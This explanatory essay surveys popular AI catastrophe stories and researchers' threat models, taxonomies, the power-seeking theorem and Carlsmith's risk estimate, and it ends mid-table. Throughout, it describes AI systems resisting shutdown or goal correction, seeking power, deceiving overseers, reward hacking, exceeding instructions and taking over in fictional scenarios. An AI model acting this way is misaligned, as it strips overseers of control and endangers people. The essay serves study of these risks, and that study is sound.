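# Four popular stories of AI catastrophe (disregard, misuse, judgment and economic collapse) and how plausible researchers find them

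## What are the four stories, and what would make one a threat model?

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence to a large share of humanity, whether or not people later recover. Researchers, executives, screenwriters and investors have described how one might happen, and public discussion keeps returning to four plots. In the first, an AI destroys people because it does not care about them. In the second, bad actors use AI to kill. In the third, an AI judges humanity and condemns it. In the fourth, AI wrecks the economy that people depend on.

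This list of four is a convenient summary of public discussion and has no known author. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes only two broad paths, in which people either turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. This popular explainer appeared after the Anthropic researchers Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger gave public warnings in September 2026. Researchers' formal classifications also divide the risks differently.

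A few terms come up in nearly every version. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as a web browser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans, can delegate work to other agents, and operates with little or no human oversight. *Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that it can be measured against the intentions of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole, so a system may be well aligned with its user and badly misaligned with everyone else. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that in October 2025 organised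 a statement against building superintelligence, sets the threshold at outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks.

Writers on the subject also say that an AI "wants" an outcome when its behaviour steers towards that outcome. The word implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.

### The four stories

In the best-known version of the disregard story, someone asks a very capable AI to make paperclips. Its goal has no upper limit, so it takes the factories, then the mines and power stations, and eventually everything else that contains useful material, including people. It does this without malice. The example goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, and *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) still uses it as the standard picture of an insatiable agent. The story resembles the older myth of King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for and then found that his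 food turned to gold.

In the misuse story, a person deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a version of it in an essay in January 2026. A "disturbed loner" wants to kill many people but lacks the discipline or skill until an AI makes him as capable as a virologist with a doctorate. Gizmodo reported that Amodei's precedent was Aum Shinrikyo, the religious movement that released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. Biology worries Amodei more than any other field, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), because an attack could be so destructive and is so hard to defend against. In other versions, the attacker is a terrorist group or a hostile state.

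In the judgment story, an AI examines human history, decides that people deserve punishment and carries it out. The story is familiar from films, where people's offense may be war, cruelty or the ruin of nature. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), the superhero Tony Stark builds an AI to keep the peace, but it soon concludes that humans are the obstacle to peace and tries to exterminate them.

A popular version of the economic story came out in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a memo written as if from June 2028. In the scenario, as Lichtenberg (2026) summarizes it in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, companies adopt AI and make record profits. They lay off white-collar workers, who by Citrini's figures hold half of US jobs and drive about three quarters of discretionary spending. Those workers spend less,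 sales fall, and companies automate more to protect their margins. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, the stock market falls 38% from its peak, and the mortgage market cracks as borrowers with excellent credit permanently lose their incomes. In its preface, which appears in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citrini calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction". Some investors may still have sold shares because of it, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that week's market dip may have been the first that a self-published work of fiction helped cause.

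### From story to threat model

A story needs only a cause, a culprit and an ending. Bales defines a threat model as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe. Such an assessment needs named steps, conditions that somebody can check at each step, and an outcome precise enough that people could agree on whether it had happened.

Much writing about AI and extinction falls short of this standard. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) complains that authors mostly describe the danger in vague and *a priori* terms, without a step-by-step route from today's systems to a threat against humanity. He proposes starting with three elements: a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event that releases it, and the consequence (the resulting damage). For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN)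 weapons, the hazard is an AI model with weapons-relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A flowchart then shows the steps in between.

To turn Amodei's story of the loner into a threat model, we would ask specific questions. Does the AI model give him knowledge he could not find elsewhere? Can he obtain the materials and do the laboratory work himself? Could he avoid being noticed? People can investigate each of these questions, and a "no" at any essential point rules out that particular route.

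AI companies use the method too, some more carefully than others. Meta's safety framework defines it as identifying how "different threat actors could leverage frontier AI" to produce specific catastrophic outcomes, then tracing the causal pathways to each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says Meta should go further and work out the individual steps of every pathway with event trees or fault trees, the branching diagrams that safety engineers use to trace how one failure leads to another.

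Meta's wording also shows why the term is awkward. "Threat modelling" comes from computer security, where there is always an attacker. Chin points out that some AI risks have no clear threat actor, and he prefers "risk pathway modelling". His objection is fair, since the paperclip story and Citrini's memo have no attacker. But people who write about catastrophe have kept using the term in Bales's wider sense, which has the advantage of covering all four stories.

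What checking looks like in practice is easiest to see in Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They start from threat models in which an AI system seeks power and resists correction, and they break the danger into eight properties:

- agency, which covers autonomy, generality and the complexity of the system's goals
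- autonomous replication, or copying itself without help
- goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training examples and goes wrong on new ones
- persuasion
- reward hacking, or earning a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances
- strategic deception

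Researchers can run an experiment on whether a model misleads its testers, but not on whether an AI will take over the world. Uuk and colleagues collected 19 studies of the kind that can be run and checked whether each test measures the intended property at all, whether it covers the property's full range, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They did not model how the eight properties would work together, so even positive results for all eight would leave part of the chain unexamined.

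That gap matters because evidence for one step towards catastrophe does not by itself support the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lays out an illustrative sequence in which a hazardous process starts, has real effects, spreads widely, continues despite every attempt to intervene and becomes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, after which efforts at recovery also fail. Each transition needs its own argument. An experiment showing that a model can deceive its testers is evidence about the early steps, but not about whether survivors could rebuild.

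Citrini's story is a fictional memo from 2028, but by this measure it is close to a threat model. Its steps come in order, and several include numbers that any statistical office could check. The rest of the story depends on the condition that the wages companies stop paying don't return to the economy as spending elsewhere. Citrini calls the result a feedback loop "with no natural brake". The memo can't settle whether a brake exists, but economists can investigate it.

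### Arguing for the future or assuming it

Nobody knows what future AI will be like, so every threat model about it has to deal with that uncertainty. Bales describes two ways to do this. An author can argue that certain claims about the future are plausible, or can assume them and ask how likely catastrophe would then be. The second approach produces a conditional threat model.

Bales's own model depends on several assumptions, which he states openly. He assumes that power stays spread among many people, companies and governments, and that change comes fast, though slowly enough for people to engage with it. He also assumes that AI agents multiply but none resembles the paperclip maker, and that AI becomes much more capable and spreads through the economy, the military and research. Given these assumptions, he asks whether several harms, such as disinformation, wider access to weapons and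 growing inequality, could worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. He does not claim or try to prove that this will happen. He compares himself to NASA engineers who, before a mission, study the failures that are plausible enough to deserve attention.

The disregard story usually comes with more argument for its premises. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct it roughly as follows. People cannot specify exactly what they want from an AI. Almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and to stay switched on. These are instrumental goals, useful for achieving other goals. An AI that can improve itself may quickly pass human ability. When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists, and they lose because it is superintelligent. The early steps come with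 reasons, but the last assumes that the system has already improved itself to superintelligence. A single threat model can therefore argue for some of its premises and assume others.

The difference affects what counts as an objection. Someone who expects superintelligence to be a century away can accept every inference in a model that begins "suppose superintelligence arrives" and still deny that the model should guide policy now. The same person would disagree directly with an author who argues that superintelligence is near. Bales assumes there is no insatiable agent, so a proof that none will ever exist would undermine the paperclip story but not his model.

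### Three endings

People use AI "doom" to mean different outcomes. This makes p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, ambiguous too. Axios noted that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Scholars also use terms inconsistently. Swoboda and colleagues found that both believers and critics use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms, and they proposed reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction. Bales follows the philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which humanity could survive. Chin considers several million deaths enough to make a risk catastrophic.

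Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endings, and their distinctions are worth keeping:

- **Extinction** means that no living human being remains. The death of billions would fall short of it.
- **Irreversible collapse** means that people survive but permanently lose the capacity to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. A collapse that lasts for centuries is still reversible if recovery remains possible.
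- **Disempowerment** means that people permanently lose meaningful influence over the future, along with any realistic way of getting it back. They might be numerous, healthy and rich.

None of these implies another. Civilisation may survive an economic collapse, and scattered populations may outlive civilisation, so an argument for extinction has to explain how everyone would die, including the last survivors.

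The later steps can greatly change the probability of reaching one of the three endings. Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and q the probability that people avoid all three endings after one. The probability of reaching an ending through a catastrophe is then p × (1 − q). With invented figures of 10% for p and 95% for q, this is 0.5%. Using this formula alone assumes that the endings have zero probability without a prior catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki add a term for that possibility, which is chiefly gradual disempowerment as people hand over one decision after another.

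The four stories, as people usually tell them, end differently. The paperclip maker kills everyone by accident, while Ultron sets out to do it deliberately. The loner causes mass death, but his story is usually vague about who survives. Citrini's memo describes a severe recession and a financial crisis, not extinction or mass death.

### What each story takes for granted

The plots also need different things from the AI and from the people around it.

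| Story | Who or what intends harm | What the AI must want | Which human institutions must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Nobody; the harm is a side effect | A goal that conflicts with human survival or control, plus resources and continued operation as means to it | Developers' testing and oversight; anyone with the power to block its release or shut it down |
| Misuse | A person, group or state | Nothing of its own; it only has to help | Developers' safeguards and security; controls on dangerous materials; police, intelligence and public health services |
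| Judgment | The AI itself | To punish or remove people, because it holds that they deserve it | Developers' control over the values a system learns; testing, oversight and shutdown |
| Economic collapse | Nobody; companies are cutting costs | Nothing beyond doing its assigned work well | Labour markets, banks, central banks, and governments' tax and welfare systems |

The disregard and judgment stories require misalignment in the ordinary sense. The loner in the misuse story needs an AI that does what its user asks, and the companies in Citrini's economic collapse story need one that does its job. If a developer learned to make AI systems perfectly obedient, that would rule out the paperclip maker but might help the loner.

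Popular versions of these stories tend to skip the last column. In the paperclip story, nobody at the company seems to notice the second factory, and in the Ultron story, no regulator or review board could stop Tony Stark. Sienicki and Sienicki list the barriers that would have to fail in a case of this kind: technical alignment, evaluation before release, containment, governance, emergency intervention and finally recovery. A threat model has to explain why each barrier in its path would fail.

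## How do researchers sort the ways AI could cause a catastrophe?

Researchers have published many classifications of AI risk. They differ mainly in the aspect of an event they sort by. For example, an engineered pandemic could start with a lone killer, a state weapons programme, a company or an AI acting without orders. Researchers who sort by weapon would group these four cases together, but those who sort by culprit would separate them and probably suggest a different safeguard for each.

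### Sorting by intent

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, ask who meant to kill. Their subject is *omnicide*, an event that kills all or almost all humans. They first ask whether an intent to kill lay behind the event. If it did, they ask whether the intent belonged to a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. This gives five classes, and they wrote a fictional scenario for each:

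- **Unintentional.** Machines take over the economy and the farmland, and most people starve.
- **States.** Countries hand their defence to drone fleets with fixed rules for retaliation, and small clashes grow into a world war.
- **Institutions.** Robotics companies end up fighting their own governments. One releases a pathogen and offers its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but the bargaining fails.
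- **Individuals.** Small groups who want everyone dead rehearse their attack in simulated worlds until it works.
- **AI.** A social media company's AI obtains a copy of a more general system. Together they seize the internet, win a war with the help of human allies and later kill the survivors.

The five classes cover every omnicide. One class is for omnicides that nobody and nothing intended. Any other omnicide must have been intended by somebody or something, and the other four classes include every candidate, provided that "institution" and "individual" are broad enough to include a sect or a gang.

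These classes can still overlap. For example, a government, a company it hires and the company's AI might each intend to kill. To put every event in exactly one class, Critch and Tsimerman go through the classes in the order above and stop at the first match, so this example counts as a state omnicide. As a result, the AI class contains only events in which no human intended to kill, so its size understates how often an AI's own aims would contribute.

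The tree leaves out any catastrophe that most people survive. Critch and Tsimerman also explicitly exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. The tree assigns no probabilities, so its five classes aren't necessarily equally likely.

A classification can also cover every case without being useful. In *TASRA*, an earlier taxonomy, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) give the example of sorting harms by whether they happen on a prime-numbered day of the month, which would cover every harm but teach nobody anything. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests ways to prevent them.

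### Other questions, other groups

TASRA covers harm to a whole society, a much broader subject than omnicide, and sorts it into six types based on who made the AI and what they expected or intended. If no unified group is mainly accountable for the technology, the type is "diffusion of responsibility". If there is such a group but its members expected no major effect on society, the harm was "bigger than expected". If they expected a large effect but no substantial risk, it was "worse than expected". If they saw the danger and went ahead without intending harm, the type is "willful indifference". The last two types cover intended harm, one by criminals and the other by states.

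Critch and Russell give the 2010 "flash crash" as a real example of diffuse responsibility. Trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. The crash is good evidence that automated systems can together do serious harm that no single company has caused, but weak evidence that such an event could become a catastrophe, because people reversed the damage afterwards.

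Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sort by the source of the danger, so that each category suggests a place to intervene:

- *Malicious use* covers people who intentionally cause harm with AI, and the remedies include better biosecurity and restricted access to the most dangerous models.
- An *AI race* is a structural cause, in which competition pushes companies and countries to deploy unsafe systems or hand over control to them.
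- *Organizational risks* are accidents in the complicated organisations that build and run AI.
- *Rogue AIs* are systems that people cannot control, for example because they pursue a flawed objective to an extreme or deceive their overseers.

These four categories can overlap. For example, a race might make a company careless, which might let thieves copy a model and use it to kill people. Putting such a case in only one category would leave out part of the explanation.

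Government advisers tend to use a different division. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which result from widespread use of AI across society. It covers fraud and unreliable answers as well as possible catastrophes. Loss of control comes under malfunctions if AI systems actively undermine human control, and partly under systemic risks if people lose control gradually by relying on AI for important decisions.

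Other researchers give catastrophe its own category. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) separates "catastrophic and existential" risks from "social cognition and structural" ones and rates the evidence for each. The evidence for the catastrophic group comes mainly from tests of AI capabilities and expert judgement, because there has been little real-world exposure. The paper puts changes in employment in the structural group. This scheme makes the state of the evidence easy to see, but an economic disruption that grows into a catastrophe doesn't fit neatly into either group.

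### The lists of September 2026

After the September 2026 warnings, journalists and academics offered shorter lists. The shortest, in Axios, had two paths, misuse and loss of control. *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press article (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), opened with an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and a planet covered in paperclip factories. The first two are weapons and the third is a goal, so all three could easily occur in the same story.

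The article also quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council on frontier risk. He called the arguments "sci-fi" and said they help AI companies recruit. That is a good reason to distrust a company's account of its own importance, but it doesn't identify a step that would fail in any particular scenario.

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, offered a ranking in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans*. He starts with the scenario he considers least probable:

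1. A superintelligence kills everyone by a method people cannot imagine, just as a dog cannot imagine thermonuclear war.
2. The paperclip maker consumes the planet, though Walsh doubts that it could get past planning permission and the courts.
3. An AI designs and releases a pathogen.
4. AI causes a nuclear war, either by getting into command systems or by feeding false intelligence to the military.

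The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity* also names social disruption through misinformation, which would be the fifth scenario and the most probable. According to the newspaper's summary, Walsh has doubts about the pandemic scenario because viruses that spread easily tend to be less lethal. Nuclear command networks are supposed to be isolated from the internet, but he points out that the Stuxnet worm reached isolated Iranian centrifuges in 2010 on a USB drive.

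Walsh says his list also runs roughly from the vaguest scenario to the most precise. Precision makes a scenario easier to check, which matters for a threat model, but it doesn't make the scenario more likely, since each added detail is one more thing that has to happen. "An AI starts a nuclear war" must be at least as probable as "an AI starts a nuclear war by forging a satellite image". The ranking therefore needs separate arguments about each mechanism, which Walsh begins to give in his remarks on viruses and isolated networks.

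His list mostly describes what would kill people, so a single item can fit several classes in the Critch–Tsimerman tree. A pathogen could belong to any of the four classes that involve intent, depending on who released it. Nuclear war after a false alarm would be a state omnicide if it killed almost everyone, because the leaders who launched the missiles meant to kill their enemies.

### Where the four stories fall

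Applying each work's definitions to the popular stories gives these results:

| Story | Critch and Tsimerman | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard: the paperclip maker | AI or unintentional | Rogue AIs | Bigger than expected | Malfunctions |
| Misuse: the loner | Individuals | Malicious use | Criminal weaponization | Malicious use |
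| Judgment: Ultron | AI | Rogue AIs | Worse than expected | Malfunctions |
| Economic collapse: Citrini's memo | Outside the tree | AI race | Diffusion of responsibility | Systemic risks |

The loner is easy to place in the tree if he kills nearly everyone. If he killed ten million people, it would be a catastrophe by most definitions, but it would fall outside the tree. Citrini's recession falls outside it for the same reason. If the collapse led to worldwide famine, it would count as unintentional.

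Ultron intends to exterminate people, so his story belongs in the AI class. TASRA has no such class because its questions concern the creators' intentions. Under TASRA, the story would count as "worse than expected", because Tony Stark expected his peacekeeping machine to have a large and good effect. Critch and Tsimerman also include characters who want to punish humanity for genocide, oppression and environmental damage, but these are human terrorists with AI assistants, so their story belongs in a different class from Ultron's.

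The paperclip maker is harder to place, because the deaths are a side effect of its goal. They are unintentional if intent means that death is the aim or a chosen means. But the two classes overlap even in Critch and Tsimerman's own examples. In their scenario for the AI class, the machines finally harvest people as building materials, which is nearly how the paperclip story ends. In their unintentional scenario, machines kill human protesters as pests. A reasonable way to separate the classes is to ask whether the system plans any killing. A paperclip maker would then belong in the AI class if it kills engineers to stop them from switching it off, but in the unintentional class if people die only because it ruins the harvest.

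Suppose a man orders an AI agent to murder a business rival. The agent treats the police, and eventually everyone else, as obstacles, and kills almost the whole human race. Although the man wanted only one death, Critch and Tsimerman count an omnicide as intentional if it results from an intent to kill only some people. They compare this to *transferred intent*, the legal doctrine under which an intended murder that kills bystanders makes their deaths murder too. Both the man and the agent intended to kill, but individuals come before AI in the order, so the event belongs to the class for individuals.

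Small changes to this example would change its classification. If the man had asked the agent only to bankrupt his rival and it chose to kill, no human would have intended a death, and the event would move to the AI class. If the agent had shut down power grids to bankrupt the rival, with no plan to kill anyone, the deaths would be unintentional. In all three versions, the agent went far beyond its instructions. Screening users for murderous requests might stop the original version but would do little about the other two. If the agent had stayed within its instructions, the omnicide would not have happened in any version, though the rival might still have died in the original.

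Other classifications sort similar cases differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers people who direct an AI to undermine human control in its chapter on loss of control, which it groups with malfunctions. Both placements are defensible because the person and the AI are both necessary causes. Recording both is more useful for prevention than debating which label applies.

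### What the popular list leaves out

None of the four popular stories clearly covers a war between states. In the war Critch and Tsimerman describe, automation first makes countries less dependent on trade, so they have less to lose from conflict. Drones then replace soldiers, and AI takes over command because it can coordinate millions of drones at once. Leaders who want to look tough write stricter "red lines" into the software. One violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses another red line, and a leader who tries to reverse the process looks weak.

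The route to escalation is fairly clear, but the scenario includes little detail on how the fighting goes on to kill almost everyone. Still, a hard-coded red line would remove a safeguard that has worked before, which is a person able to prevent a launch. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a Soviet submarine whose captain and political officer agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and talked the captain out of it.

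The popular stories also leave out careless organisations. The usual plots require a killer, a hostile machine or at least an AI with a disastrous goal, but Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle disaster happened without any of these. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI developer could accidentally leak a dangerous model, have it stolen or suppress its own staff's concerns. In one of Critch and Russell's stories, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train a filter, then accidentally releases the collection, and people who want to incite hatred start using it. Better alignment wouldn't have helped, because the AI did exactly what the researchers wanted and the company mishandled the result.

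Another omission is a seizure of power by a few people. Hendrycks and colleagues include this under malicious use, because AI could give a small group the surveillance and censorship it needs to make its power permanent. They count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe even if the population survives. A misuse story about mass murder would not cover this outcome, and neither would the Critch–Tsimerman tree, because a regime can disempower almost everyone while keeping them alive.

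The last large omission is competition between developers. It rarely gets a story of its own, perhaps because it has no villain and no particular ending. The tree has no class for it either, because competition isn't an intention.

### How competition feeds all four stories

Competition can make cautious people act recklessly. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to spend three more months testing a model. In this invented example, each earns a profit of 3 if both test and 2 if neither does. If only one tests, it earns 1 and its rival, which releases first, earns 4. Each company therefore earns more by skipping the tests, whether its rival tests (4 instead of 3) or not (2 instead of 1). So both skip the tests and earn 2, although they would both have preferred to test and earn 3 each.

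Real companies have more than two choices, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure. A developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor, and countries face a similar choice if they think others are not taking precautions. Much of the harm would also fall on outsiders, so it wouldn't reduce the companies' profits. Customers have less reason to punish a developer for a product that endangers other people than for one that fails them.

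In the example, both companies would be better off if a rule required them both to test. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though the report finds limited evidence about how well these work over time. Hendrycks and colleagues propose safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI. Agreements between countries are harder to enforce than a rule for two companies under one government.

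In the disregard story, competition weakens the checks that might catch a bad goal. It also gives companies a reason to give a system more tools and wider permissions before they understand how it behaves. Companies taking the same shortcuts could fail to catch a system with Ultron's values, but the shortcuts wouldn't explain why it had those values, so competition supports the judgment story less than the others.

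Misuse becomes more likely when many developers make similar models, because the least cautious one can release a dangerous model even if the others hold theirs back. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Axios notes that some competing models are free and have open weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a model on their own computers. One company's restriction does little to stop a killer who can download an equally capable model from another.

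In the economic story, the most important competition is among the companies that use AI. Each of Citrini's fictional firms has more reason to replace workers once its rivals have cut their costs. Critch and Russell take this further in a story called "The Production Web". Managers automate their own jobs, and companies that keep people fall behind because their products cost more. Eventually the automated companies trade mostly with one another and no longer need human workers or customers. A manager who saw the danger early could refuse to automate, but the company would soon lose its business to cheaper rivals.

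## Why might an AI destroy people it has nothing against?

Competition can explain why a company would release a dangerous AI system, but the disregard story also needs a reason the system would be dangerous when nobody built it to hurt people and it bears them no grudge. The usual explanation is that people would be in the way, just as frogs are in the way of a builder who drains a marsh and has nothing against them.

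Written out as an argument, the story has five steps:

1. **Capability does not fix goals.** A system can be extremely good at getting what it pursues, whatever that happens to be.
2. **Training may produce goals nobody chose.** Developers reward behaviour they can measure, and they cannot simply read off the goals that result.
3. **Resources and continued operation serve most goals.** This makes them natural instrumental goals.
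4. **People use those resources and can interfere.** They need land and energy, and they might switch the system off or build a rival.
5. **A capable enough system prevails.** If its plans conflict with theirs, people lose.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that a system could benefit from harming people because they threaten its plans or compete with it for power. It would not need to hate them or want the atoms in their bodies. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, trace the conflict to scarce resources and humanity's plans to control AI. Attempts at control could cause conflict even if resources were plentiful, because a system whose goals people would want to correct has a reason to avoid correction.

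AI Impacts' *Scenarios and supporting arguments* rates an argument of this kind as the most suggestive one for an AI catastrophe, "though not watertight". Destroying everything is very improbable, so the burden of proof is high.

### What the paperclips were meant to show

The paperclip maker first appeared in Bostrom's (2003) *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in a list of ways superintelligence would differ from other technologies. Bostrom used it to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. People rarely make willing slaves, he wrote, but a superintelligence might serve humanity with no desire to rebel. It might also have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist any attempt to change it. This was a claim about which minds are possible, and it weakened both the fear of a resentful machine and the hope of a kind one.

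A system would resist changes to its top goal because it judges them by the goal it has now. If its goal is X and someone offers to change it to Y, the system refuses because a future version that pursues Y would probably achieve less X. The same reasoning protects good goals, since a friendly system would have no reason to make itself unfriendly. Bostrom therefore wanted developers to give a superintelligence a clearly identified, benevolent top goal. He doubted that the argument applies to humans, whose drives compete and who may have no top goal.

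Later in the paper, a "well-meaning team of programmers" creates the paperclip maker by making a big mistake in its goal system. Although the standard picture of AI doom comes from this paper, Bostrom concluded that people should develop superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could protect them from other dangers.

Today's developers train a language model by repeatedly adjusting it to score better on some measure, rather than by writing a top goal into it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, collects examples of what can go wrong in training. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. Its reward depended on how high the top of the red brick was when the agent let go, so it learned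 to stand the brick on end and let it fall.

Both are cases of reward hacking. In a case of goal misgeneralisation, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys came to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

These cases show that the second step can happen in simple systems, where it did little harm. Thorstad accepts that more advanced systems will be misaligned to some degree. But a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without being dangerous, and the disregard story requires a much larger error than that.

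### A theorem about keeping options open

For years, the third step rested on examples. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that was told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turned the planet into computers to do it. Critics replied that people with such fears were just projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

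Turner and colleagues describe the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They keep the states and actions fixed, vary the rewards, and examine which actions are optimal most often.

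A simplified version of their main example has an agent at a junction with three possible moves:

- **Shut down.** The agent stays off for ever.
- **Go left.** It enters a room with one place to settle, L.
- **Go right.** It enters a room with two places to settle, R1 and R2.

The agent can therefore end up in any of four states, which have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. If only the long-run average reward matters, the agent should head for the state with reward 4. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to arrange the rewards.

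| Where the highest reward is | Best first move | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Shut down | 6 |
| L | Go left | 6 |
| R1 or R2 | Go right | 12 |

Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 arrangements, and going right is best twice as often as going left. The agent avoids shutdown because staying on leaves three possible destinations and being off is only one, not because it has a survival instinct.

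With n places to settle, shutdown is best in 1 out of every n + 1 arrangements. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*, where dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. For most ways of assigning rewards, including many very unlike the game's real score, the best policy avoids immediate death.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it in a state s as

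Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average, over possible reward functions, of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

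The general theorem is roughly that if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal at least as often as the second when the rewards are shuffled among the states. This holds for any starting reward function. In the original example, Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the shuffles. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised this to at least three quarters, the same share as in the table.

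### Why the theorem does not settle what trained models do

Turner and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their proofs cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely, while real tasks involve hidden information and trained systems are rarely optimal. The 2022 paper relaxes the optimality requirement, but its results still require a decision procedure that people could direct toward many different goals. Designers also try to choose good rewards, so not all arrangements of rewards are equally likely. In the example, a developer who wants the agent to accept shutdown can assign the reward of 4 to the off state.

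During training, developers use a reward as a signal to adjust a model. The finished model might pursue the reward, something that usually accompanied it in training, or no single goal at all. We can't work out which from a theorem about the best policy for a given reward.

Thorstad mainly objects to the counting. Suppose a man could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. If we shuffled how much he values each of those four outcomes, most shuffles would make him prefer a crime. Nobody concludes from this that he is probably a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random, and training does not assign an AI's values at random either.

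He also proposes replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland had 97 places to settle and the two rooms had three between them, Dreamland would contain the highest reward in 97% of arrangements. If agents would really go there, the danger has an easy fix. But a sensible agent might see that Dreamland is much like being off and value it accordingly, which would mean that the number of states was always a poor guide to its behaviour.

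The objection is convincing against anyone who uses the theorem to estimate the probability of rebellion. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that an agent planning towards a distant result will usually achieve less of it if switched off. Developers therefore have to deliberately build in acceptance of shutdown.

Thorstad separates three claims that are easily confused: that power is useful for a wide range of goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He notes that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The disregard story depends on the third claim, but the theorem by Turner and colleagues addresses only the first. For the third, they offer only a conjecture that optimal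 policies tend to gather resources at other agents' expense.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith's report does not depend on the theorem. He wrote it in 2021 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, and asked how likely power-seeking AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would let them do.

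He gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
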